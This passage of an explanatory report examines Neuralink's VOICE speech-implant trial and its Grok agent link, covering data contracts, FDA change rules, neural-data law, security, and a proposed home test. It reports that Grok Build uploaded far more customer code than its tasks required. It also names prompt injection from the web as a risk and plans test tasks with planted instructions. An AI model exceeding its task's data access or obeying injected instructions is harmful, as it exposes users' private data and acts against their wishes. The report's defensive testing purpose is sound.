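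| Decoded text | Shock's devices, Neuralink, the app he writes in, and xAI if the text is an order | Whether it keeps sentences he corrected or never sent |
| Screen contents | His computer, xAI, perhaps Neuralink | Whether the agent captures the whole screen, and how often |
| Agent's logs | Neuralink, xAI | Who can read them |
| Old voice recordings and the cloned voice | His family, Neuralink, any outside supplier of the voice software | Where the voice software runs |
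| Call audio | His phone, the phone company, the person he calls | Whether Bloom keeps a copy |

### What the privacy terms allow

A BCI company's public privacy policy may not cover its study participants. Synchron's *Privacy Policy* and Paradromics' policy both exclude clinical trials, leaving them to the study protocol and consent form. Neuralink probably relies on its consent form too, but no published account of VOICE describes the form's data terms.

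Grok's terms are public. The company behind it, formerly xAI, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), which explains the name in 凤凰网's report. It updated two sets of terms on 27 October 2026, two days before the video came out. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) cover personal accounts, and its business *Terms of Service* (2026) cover companies that build Grok into their own products. Business customers can choose a "zero data retention" service.

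| | Consumer account | Business account | Business account, zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the contract | The user | Neuralink | Neuralink |
| Training on the content | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default | Not by default |
| Deletion | Up to 30 days after the user asks, with legal exceptions | Within 30 days of the session, with exceptions | On delivery of the answer, or within an hour |

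The consumer terms would be a poor fit for Shock. A user keeps ownership of his content but gives SpaceXSI an "irrevocable, perpetual" right to use it, and any voice in it, for any purpose. He also accepts responsibility for whatever the agent does, including sending messages and dealing with banks. If the agent sent Dan a false promise of $2,000, SpaceXSI would point to that clause. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) advised people not to share personal or sensitive information with Grok, but someone whose agent reads his email can't follow that advice.

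The business terms would normally cover a prototype built through the API. They require the customer to send personal data only through the zero-retention service. Health information protected by HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, also needs a separate signed agreement. Neuralink may have met both conditions, or a private contract with its sister company may replace the standard terms.

Zero retention protects privacy, but if the agent emails the wrong clinic, SpaceXSI will have no copy of the exchange to investigate, so Neuralink has to keep its own log. A participant would also have no direct contract with SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the company aims to report a security breach to its customer, in this case Neuralink, within 48 hours. Neuralink would then have to tell the participant.

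If a customer doesn't have zero retention, SpaceXSI may also keep anonymised data derived from their use. Removing Shock's name would not be enough to make his data anonymous, because 凤凰网 has published his participant number, P21, and his emails presumably mention his wife.

It is also unclear whether Musk's companies can share users' data with each other. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes a version of xAI's privacy policy that allowed it to disclose users' feedback to "our related companies". Neuralink and SpaceXSI should state whether they count as related companies under this policy. They should also attach a dated copy of the policy, because it changes. ConductAtlas' *Right to access, correct, update or delete data* (2026) records a version dated 11 October that replaced the one it captured in July.

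SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* may also restrict medical tasks, because it bars high-stakes automated decisions about people, including medical ones. It probably allows an agent to send a request Shock has approved, but not to choose his medication.

Even good terms don't show what an agent uploads. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in July a security researcher caught Grok Build, the company's coding tool, uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. The uploads appeared to stop without users installing an update, and the company promised to delete everything it had received. Customers whose files contained passwords might still have had to change those passwords. Neuralink's engineers could run a similar check by filling a test computer with dummy emails, giving the agent a small task and recording what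 it sends.

### How the FDA treats changes during a study

An unapproved implant can be put in people only under an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to test it in a study. For a device as risky as a brain implant, the FDA and an ethics board, called an institutional review board, must both approve the study before it starts. The board reviews the risks and the informed consent process, then monitors the study once it begins.

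According to Quartz, early feasibility studies like VOICE help a company develop its concept and gather initial safety data, and they are exempt from the usual requirement to post trial details publicly. However, FDAAA TrialsTracker lists VOICE as a trial that must report results. According to Contrary Research, a larger pivotal trial is required before the FDA can approve a device like Neuralink's.

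The FDA also regulates the software. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023), for its earlier study of computer control in people with paralysis, lists the N1 User App as an investigational device alongside the implant and the surgical robot. If VOICE treats Bloom the same way, any change to Bloom also changes the device under study.

FDA rules give a sponsor, here Neuralink, three main ways to handle a change:

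1. **Approval first.** A significant change to the device's design or basic principles of operation needs FDA approval before use. The FDA has 30 days to respond.
2. **Notice within five working days.** The sponsor can make a smaller change in response to what it learns during the study, then tell the FDA.
3. **The annual report.** The sponsor can save minor changes to things like the study's purpose or monitoring procedures for its yearly update, if they don't affect participants' rights or safety.

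For early feasibility studies, the FDA accepts five-day notices for more kinds of change than usual, and it can approve a planned change in advance on condition that the sponsor's tests give good results.

The ethics board's rules are stricter on timing. The board must approve a change to the research before it begins, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. Approval of a minor change can be quick because it takes only one experienced member.

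### Where a prototype written in the home would fall

The correction tool and the lock-screen panel look like candidates for a five-day notice. They change how Shock uses decoded words, and the engineers made them after seeing where he had trouble. Neuralink may not have needed even a notice if its approved plan already allowed such changes.

The Grok link is harder to classify. Neuralink could argue that its device includes only what produces the text, and that Grok is just another program on Shock's computer. The FDA doesn't approve the websites that Noland Arbaugh opens with his cursor, for example. By this argument, the only changes to the device would be the wake phrase and the software that sends the text to Grok, and both are small.

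The counterargument is that the link lets a decoding error set off a series of actions, and that Neuralink's own engineers built the connection during a study visit. This argument is weak for an agent that can only open YouTube, but strong for one that can use a participant's email or bank account. Neuralink should ask the FDA before giving an agent that kind of access, even if its lawyers think a notice would be enough.

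The timing of approval is most in question for the phone call, because the engineers wrote its code on the morning Shock used it. Neuralink could notify the FDA within days afterward, but if the feature changed the research, the ethics board had to approve it first. The board may well have approved a protocol that lets engineers build and try features within set limits, since the purpose of an early feasibility study is to improve a device as they learn.

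Nothing published suggests that Neuralink skipped a step. The FDA generally keeps these files confidential, so outsiders can't check, but the ethics board can. The board can also ask for the test records, because the FDA's design controls still apply to investigational devices and require a company to review and test a design change before using it.

Neuralink's reporting duties could cover the agent's mistakes as well as physical injuries. The company must investigate unanticipated adverse device effects and report them to the FDA and the ethics board within ten working days. These effects include any unanticipated serious problem with the device that relates to participants' rights, safety or welfare. A report might be required if the agent forwarded a participant's medical records to a stranger, but clearly not if it opened the wrong video.

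### What "breakthrough" means

Neuralink announced in May 2025 that the FDA had granted its speech implant Breakthrough Device designation. The programme is for devices that could more effectively treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Subconscious Mind lists its benefits as more contact with the FDA, priority review and more flexible trial design.

The designation doesn't mean that the FDA has approved the implant or found it safe or effective. Neuralink still has to meet the normal legal standard before it can sell the implant. The FDA granted the designation more than a year before the Grok demonstration, so it is not an endorsement of the agent.

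### Is a decoded sentence neural data?

By the end of 2025, at least four US states had added neural data to their privacy laws. Their definitions differ, and so do the international ones:

| Rule | What it covers | Brain recordings | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Information from measuring the nervous system, if someone uses it or intends to use it for identification | Only if used to identify someone | Probably not |
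| California, in force 2025 | Information from measuring the nervous system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Yes | Arguable |
| Montana, in force 2025 | Information captured by neurotechnology, excluding physical effects such as pupil dilation | Yes | Probably |
| Connecticut, in force 2026 | Information from measuring the central nervous system | Yes | Arguable |
| MIND Act, proposed | Information from measuring the nervous system with neurotechnology | Yes | Arguable |
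| UNESCO, 2025 | Neural data, plus other data that allows inferences about mental states | Yes | Probably |
| EU data protection law | All personal data, with extra protection for health data | Yes, as health data here | Yes, with extra protection if it reveals health |

Colorado's law protects neural data only when it is used for identification, though Sacra's *Neural Data as Sensitive Personal Information* describes the law more broadly, as treating neural data as highly sensitive. Neuralink records Shock's brain to find out what he wants to say, not to identify him.

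Courts have not settled whether decoded text counts as neural data. The laws cover information "generated by" measuring the nervous system, or use similar wording. Taken literally, that includes every sentence Shock produces, because none would exist without the measurement. An ordinary email to Cheryl would then still be neural data in her inbox, which legislators can hardly have intended.

Decoded text could sensibly be treated as ordinary communication once the user chooses to send or speak it. Until then, it may include misread words, abandoned sentences and fragments of inner speech, so Neuralink should protect it as strictly as the brain recordings.

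The definitions may matter less for VOICE than they seem to. The Record reports that state consumer privacy laws don't cover research studies and clinical trials, and that HIPAA covers only certain information in a person's medical record. It quotes Kristen Mathews, a lawyer at Cooley, who says that US trial rules leave most details about data rights to consent forms, which aren't standardized. State privacy laws might still apply to SpaceXSI, because if Shock used a personal Grok account, a court might not accept that the company had collected his data as part of a trial.

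Each law also protects only the residents of its own state. Shock had his surgery in Texas, whose general privacy law doesn't list neural data as a sensitive category.

The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and recommend rules. It would not immediately give Shock new rights. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. They asked governments to protect mental privacy, but the recommendation isn't binding.

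If Neuralink ran the study in the EU, EU law would apply. Britain, where Neuralink already has participants, has very similar data protection rules. A company that handles health data needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, and usually has to assess the risks in writing beforehand. Most of the obligations fall on the controller, the company that decides how and why to use the data. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* (2025) names X.AI LLC as controller for consumer accounts. Under xAI's business terms, Neuralink would normally be the controller. An EU study would also need clearance under the medical device rules, and the AI Act may add duties for the decoder.

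### Securing the implant and the phone

An attacker near Shock could try to intercept the Bluetooth link, imitate one of the two devices or jam the connection. Encryption and secure pairing protect against interception and imitation, but nothing protects completely against jamming. That is one more reason to have a stop button that doesn't depend on the implant. The accounts of the October session don't describe the encryption.

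The phone and the internet connection are probably easier targets. A thief with the unlocked phone might reach Shock's messages and, if Bloom accepts typed text, make calls in his voice. Connecting an agent also exposes the system to prompt injection from anywhere on the web, so an attacker doesn't need to be near the user. A strong passcode and a way to erase the phone remotely would help, but he would need a second device ready because erasing the phone may also take away his ability to speak.

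An iPhone keyboard from an outside developer can send what the user writes over the internet only if the user turns on a setting called "Allow Full Access". A family can easily check that setting and ask Neuralink why the keyboard needs it.

A bad software update poses a different risk because it can reach every user. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Neuralink had 21 trial participants worldwide in January. The implant and phone should accept only updates with Neuralink's digital signature, and Neuralink should try each update on one participant's system before sending it to the rest.

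Since 2023, US law has required companies applying to sell an internet-connectable medical device to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws, and to list the device's software components. The law doesn't impose this on studies like VOICE, but FDA guidance asks companies applying to test a device in people for a shorter set of documents, including the component list, an analysis of how an attack could harm several patients at once, and a consent form that explains the security risks. If VOICE's consent form predates the Grok link, it probably needs an update.

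### Questions to put in writing

A participant or an ethics board should have written answers to these questions before the agent touches a real account:

1. Which legal entity receives each kind of data, and under which contract?
2. Does SpaceXSI receive anything besides text and screenshots, such as decoder scores or audio?
3. Does the Grok link use zero retention, and who has measured what the agent uploads?
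4. How long does Neuralink keep brain recordings and unsent text, including anything from times when the participant wasn't trying to speak?
5. What can he have deleted? FDA policy is that data collected before a participant withdraws stays in the study.
6. Can Neuralink use his recordings or voice to build products, share them with Musk's other companies, or sell them if it goes bankrupt?
7. Does the study have a certificate of confidentiality, which generally stops researchers from giving identifiable data to police or courts without consent, and does it cover the agent's logs?
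8. How did Neuralink class each change from the October session, and when did it tell the FDA and the ethics board?
9. Which changes can engineers make in a participant's home without asking the board again?
10. Who will tell the participant about a security breach, how quickly, and how will he communicate if the system has to go offline?

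## Testing whether the system works at home

A participant could get good answers to all ten questions and still not know whether the agent does what he asks. Finding out requires testing it where he will use it. VOICE, the study Shock takes part in, will produce useful data but isn't a test of that kind.

### What VOICE measures

The VOICE trial mainly measures harm from the device or the surgery in the first 12 months, with speech as a secondary measure, according to 凤凰网. ClinicalTrialsFinder lists about six participants, who all get the implant and know they have it, with no comparison group.

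The study began in October 2025. FDAAA TrialsTracker lists a completion date of October 2028, but that may only be when Neuralink expects to finish collecting data for the main measure. Another version of the entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder gives a total duration of 312 weeks, or six years, so the study could follow Shock for more than five years.

Six people are enough to reveal common harms. A complication that affects half of all recipients would almost certainly appear in at least one of them, but if it affects only one in 20, there is about a 74% chance that none of the six will have it (0.95 to the sixth power).

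The lack of a comparison group matters less for speech. People who have lost their speech to ALS don't get it back on their own, so each participant's communication before surgery is a fair baseline, as long as the researchers measure it while the participant is using the best aid he or she already has.

The entry rules also limit what can be learned from the results. Participants need a stable caregiver, so VOICE can't show how the implant would work for somebody who lives alone. The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* describes Spero Koulouras, a man with ALS whom Neuralink evaluated for its cursor trial in 2025 but did not select. He suspects he was already too good with his head-controlled mouse to show much improvement. Neuralink later contacted him about its speech trial, but he declined because his weak breathing meant he would have needed a tracheostomy, a surgical opening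 in the windpipe. He may be wrong about the cursor trial, but if a company does prefer people whose existing tools work badly, its implant will look more useful than it would be for the average patient.

VOICE doesn't test the Grok link. The registry entry lists two devices, the N1 and the robot that inserts its threads, and no AI agent. The study's safety and speech results could still be excellent even if Grok often made errors, such as emailing the wrong clinic. The timing doesn't fit either, since Shock's 12-month period for the main measure ends in January 2027, less than three months after the video came out.

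### The strongest evidence from a home

The best evidence that a speech implant can work in daily life comes from Casey Harrell, the Davis group's participant. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, follows him for nearly two years after his surgery in summer 2023, when he was 45.

For about the first nine months, Harrell could use the system only when a research assistant was present, which was two to four days a week. He used it for an average of 3.7 hours on those days. The group then changed the terms of its FDA permission so that his carers could connect the equipment. His use rose to 9.5 hours a day, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days.

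The period without researchers was therefore about 13 months, not the two years that Constantin reports. It accounts for roughly 3,500 of the more than 3,800 hours in the study. Even so, the group knows of no earlier speech implant used this way.

Harrell averaged 56 words a minute at home. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to understand his speech. He kept a full-time job. In answers published with the study, he estimates he sends 20 to 30 one-line messages and two or three longer ones on a typical day. He also joins calls, manages his finances, shops online and gives instructions to a human assistant.

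In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell says that speech decoding was "only half of the puzzle", because he could not work independently without a computer mouse. The group gave him a neural cursor for his own computer about a year after surgery, and he used the cursor for two hours a day on average.

The study's only participant, Harrell, judged the accuracy of his own sentences. Card (2026) acknowledges in *Peer Review File* that the group could not check those ratings independently. But Harrell had good reason to be honest, because the decoder learned from the sentences he marked as correct and would have got worse if he had been too generous.

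### Why the decoder did worse in daily life

The figures of over 99% in controlled tests and 92% in daily life can't be compared directly. The first is the share of words that were correct, and the second is the share of sentences that Harrell rated at least mostly correct, which for him means at least two-thirds of the words were right.

The share of perfect sentences allows a fairer comparison. At 99% word accuracy, about 90% of sentences as long as his would be perfect, but only 53% were on the first attempt. The decoder's word accuracy in daily life was therefore probably about 94% if errors were independent, or somewhat lower if they clustered, compared with more than 99% in the best tests.

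Part of the gap comes from the silent technique that he came to prefer at home, which was less accurate even in tests.

The software also improved during the study. The highest test score, 99.2%, came from a decoder the group introduced about 600 days after surgery, so most of the record of home use comes from earlier versions. Until day 412, a bug in the software that retrained the decoder in the background also lowered its accuracy at home.

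Harrell noticed another cause, which matters a great deal for an agent. He says the decoder works much better with more context and does worst on sentences of about three words or fewer. The earlier estimate that a two-word order has an 89% chance of arriving without errors assumed that words are as easy to decode in short orders as in long ones. If Harrell is right, the chance for "Open YouTube" is lower than 89%.

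Fatigue contributed too. Card also reports that the decoder produced 3,714 "sentences" while Harrell was apparently tired or asleep, after the eye tracker had gone at least two minutes without detecting his gaze. With an agent connected, each of these could have triggered a false wake.

Harrell estimates that when he opened the correction screen, he got the sentence completely right only 30% to 40% of the time. A test of an agent should therefore check whether the system offers corrections and how often they succeed.

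### How far Harrell's results apply to Neuralink

| | Harrell's system | Neuralink's N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 256, on four rigid silicon arrays | About 1,000, on thin flexible threads |
| Connection | Wires through the skin to sockets on the skull | Wireless, with a rechargeable battery |
| Computing | Four computers on a wheeled cart | A phone or computer |
| Daily setup | About 20 minutes, with a trained carer | Not published |
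| Published record of home speech | 19 months, one person | No long-term data |

The N1 is much more convenient. Shock used it to order coffee in a café, whereas Harrell can't take his cart of computers out of the house. The cart can run larger models than a phone can, but Harrell's newer decoder still typically took 1.8 seconds to finalize the wording after he finished a sentence.

More electrodes don't guarantee better results, since Harrell reached 99% accuracy with a quarter as many as the N1 has. Whether they keep picking up useful signals matters more. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of his arrays still detected nerve cells firing. This is little evidence of how well Neuralink's threads will last, since they move with the brain and have pulled back from it in an earlier participant.

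Brain signals can also weaken when the hardware is sound. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes one person who used an implant at home for seven years. Use began to fall six years after implantation and stopped when the implant became unreliable. The researchers found no technical malfunction, but the person's brain signals had weakened. זרחין is right to ask for years of evidence, because even Harrell's two good years don't guarantee that a system will still work well in its sixth year.

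### Did Neuralink come to speech too late?

The Verge argues that Neuralink spent years on cursor control while its competitors moved ahead with speech. Its reporter watched Bradford Smith take 77 seconds to write a 16-word answer with his cursor, or about 12 words a minute. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, calls Neuralink's choice a mistake. He says being able to talk to loved ones again would improve a patient's life more than anything else. Angle has an interest in this view, since his company made speech its first priority in 2015.

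Ian Burkhart, who used a BCI in a trial for about seven years, points out that insurers already pay for devices that help people communicate their health needs. He knows of no similar precedent for devices that let people use a computer.

Sergey Stavisky, who helps lead the Davis group, disagrees that Neuralink was wrong to choose cursor control over speech. When the company started in 2016, university trials had already shown that cursor control worked well enough to build a product on, and he didn't move into speech until 2019. He has been a paid consultant for Neuralink, but he also has a connection to Paradromics' trial, so he isn't simply defending a client.

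Not all patients would put speech first. Koulouras, who writes code and designs objects in 3D, would choose cursor control over speech "by a mile". But he also finds family gatherings "torturous" because he can't joke in real time.

Neuralink's later results answer part of the criticism. The Verge reports that the speech trial uses the same hardware as the cursor trials, so the earlier work was not wasted, and that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week. Neuralink was later than the university laboratories, but it released its video of Shock talking six months before Angle's company, Paradromics, announced its first participant's free conversation in September 2026.

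Harrell had been using his speech implant at home since 2024, so The Verge's statement that such implants had "only been used in controlled lab settings" was already out of date. If anything, this strengthens the case that Neuralink was behind the universities. The company has shown that it can catch up on speed but has not published a comparable record of home use.

An agent could give someone who has only a speech decoder some of the computer access that Harrell gets from his cursor, which makes the choice between speech and a cursor less stark. A home test should measure how much of that access the agent provides.

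### A home test of the agent

*Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* tested spoken commands over three months. A participant with ALS used six commands to operate computer applications whenever he or she chose, and the researchers did not retrain the decoder in that time. Its median accuracy was about 91%, so it got roughly one command in 11 wrong. The electrodes lay on the surface of the brain, unlike the N1's, so the N1 might do better or worse, but the result shows that a short list of commands does not guarantee reliability.

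An agent needs a broader test:

1. A researcher from outside Neuralink writes 30 tasks based on what the participant does in an ordinary week, and defines in advance what the finished result must look like. Ten tasks involve looking something up, ten make a change that is easy to reverse, and ten send or change something that affects other people. All use dummy accounts.
2. Some tasks include a rare surname or leave out a detail that the agent should ask about. A few lead to a page with a planted instruction.
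3. The participant sees each goal as a picture, such as a calendar with the appointment moved to Thursday, so he has to put the order into his own words.
4. He does each task in four ways, in random order: with a silent order to the agent, with an order to the agent that he types by eye gaze, with a neural cursor, and with eye gaze alone. If he can't use one of these, the researchers leave it out and say so.
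5. The engineers stay away. A carer can set up the equipment as on any other day, but any further help means that the attempt doesn't count as a success.
6. Somebody who doesn't know which method the participant used checks the final state of the accounts.
7. The researchers repeat the test after one, three, six and 12 months, with new tasks of the same kinds.

Comparing gaze-typed orders with silent ones helps separate the agent's mistakes from the decoder's. If Grok does well with typed orders and badly with silent ones, the problem is mostly in the decoding, and a better agent won't help much.

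One round has 120 attempts. At two minutes each, they would take four hours, which the participant could spread over eight half-hour sessions.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Success without help | Correct results out of all attempts, including abandoned ones |
| Time | From the start of the order to the correct result, including reading and corrections |
| False wakes | Every time the agent wakes without an order during 30 ordinary days and nights |
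| Interventions | Corrections, rejected plans, stops and help from a carer |
| Harmful actions | Unwanted messages, payments, deletions and disclosures, with those the user blocked listed separately |
| Fatigue | The participant's rating before and after each session, and his word error rate on set sentences at both times |
| Change over months | All of the above in each round, with the software versions and the number of working electrodes |

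The researchers can't measure false wakes in the task sessions because the participant spends most of that time giving real orders. They need to log false wakes during ordinary life, including television, visitors, phone calls and sleep, with the agent connected only to dummy accounts.

Testers should also count the actions the user blocks. If he stops ten wrong emails at the approval step, the step is working, but the agent is still making mistakes, and he may miss one when he is tired.

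The agent doesn't have to be better than eye gaze on every measure. A participant might reasonably prefer it even if it takes just as long, provided it leaves him with more energy for talking to his family. But the researchers should write down what would count as good enough before the first attempt, and publish every result, so that they can't later choose whichever measure makes the agent look best.

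### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the agent completes 30 tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 10%.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* that still gives such a run at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. This is the rule of three, applied earlier as a rough guide to the San Francisco speech detector.

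| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

For someone who has the agent send one message a day, a 10% failure rate means a wrong message about every ten days, and a 1% rate means three or four a year.

The YouTube demonstration belongs in the first row, and even that may give it too much credit, because the rule holds only if nobody chose which trial to show. If an agent failed 80% of the time, a team that made ten attempts would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show.

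The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so two failures in 300 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

The trials also have to resemble the tasks that matter. Opening YouTube 300 times would show almost nothing about sending email. In the home test, the participant would give 150 silent orders over the five rounds, but only 50 of them would affect other people. Even if all 50 succeeded, the true failure rate for such orders could be as high as about 6%.

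Getting that figure down to 1% would take 300 risky tasks, which is a lot to ask of somebody with ALS. Engineers could do much of the testing themselves by typing orders that contain decoding errors, as described earlier, and repeating the test for each new version of Grok. That would test the agent and its safeguards, but not how well the participant checks what the agent shows him.
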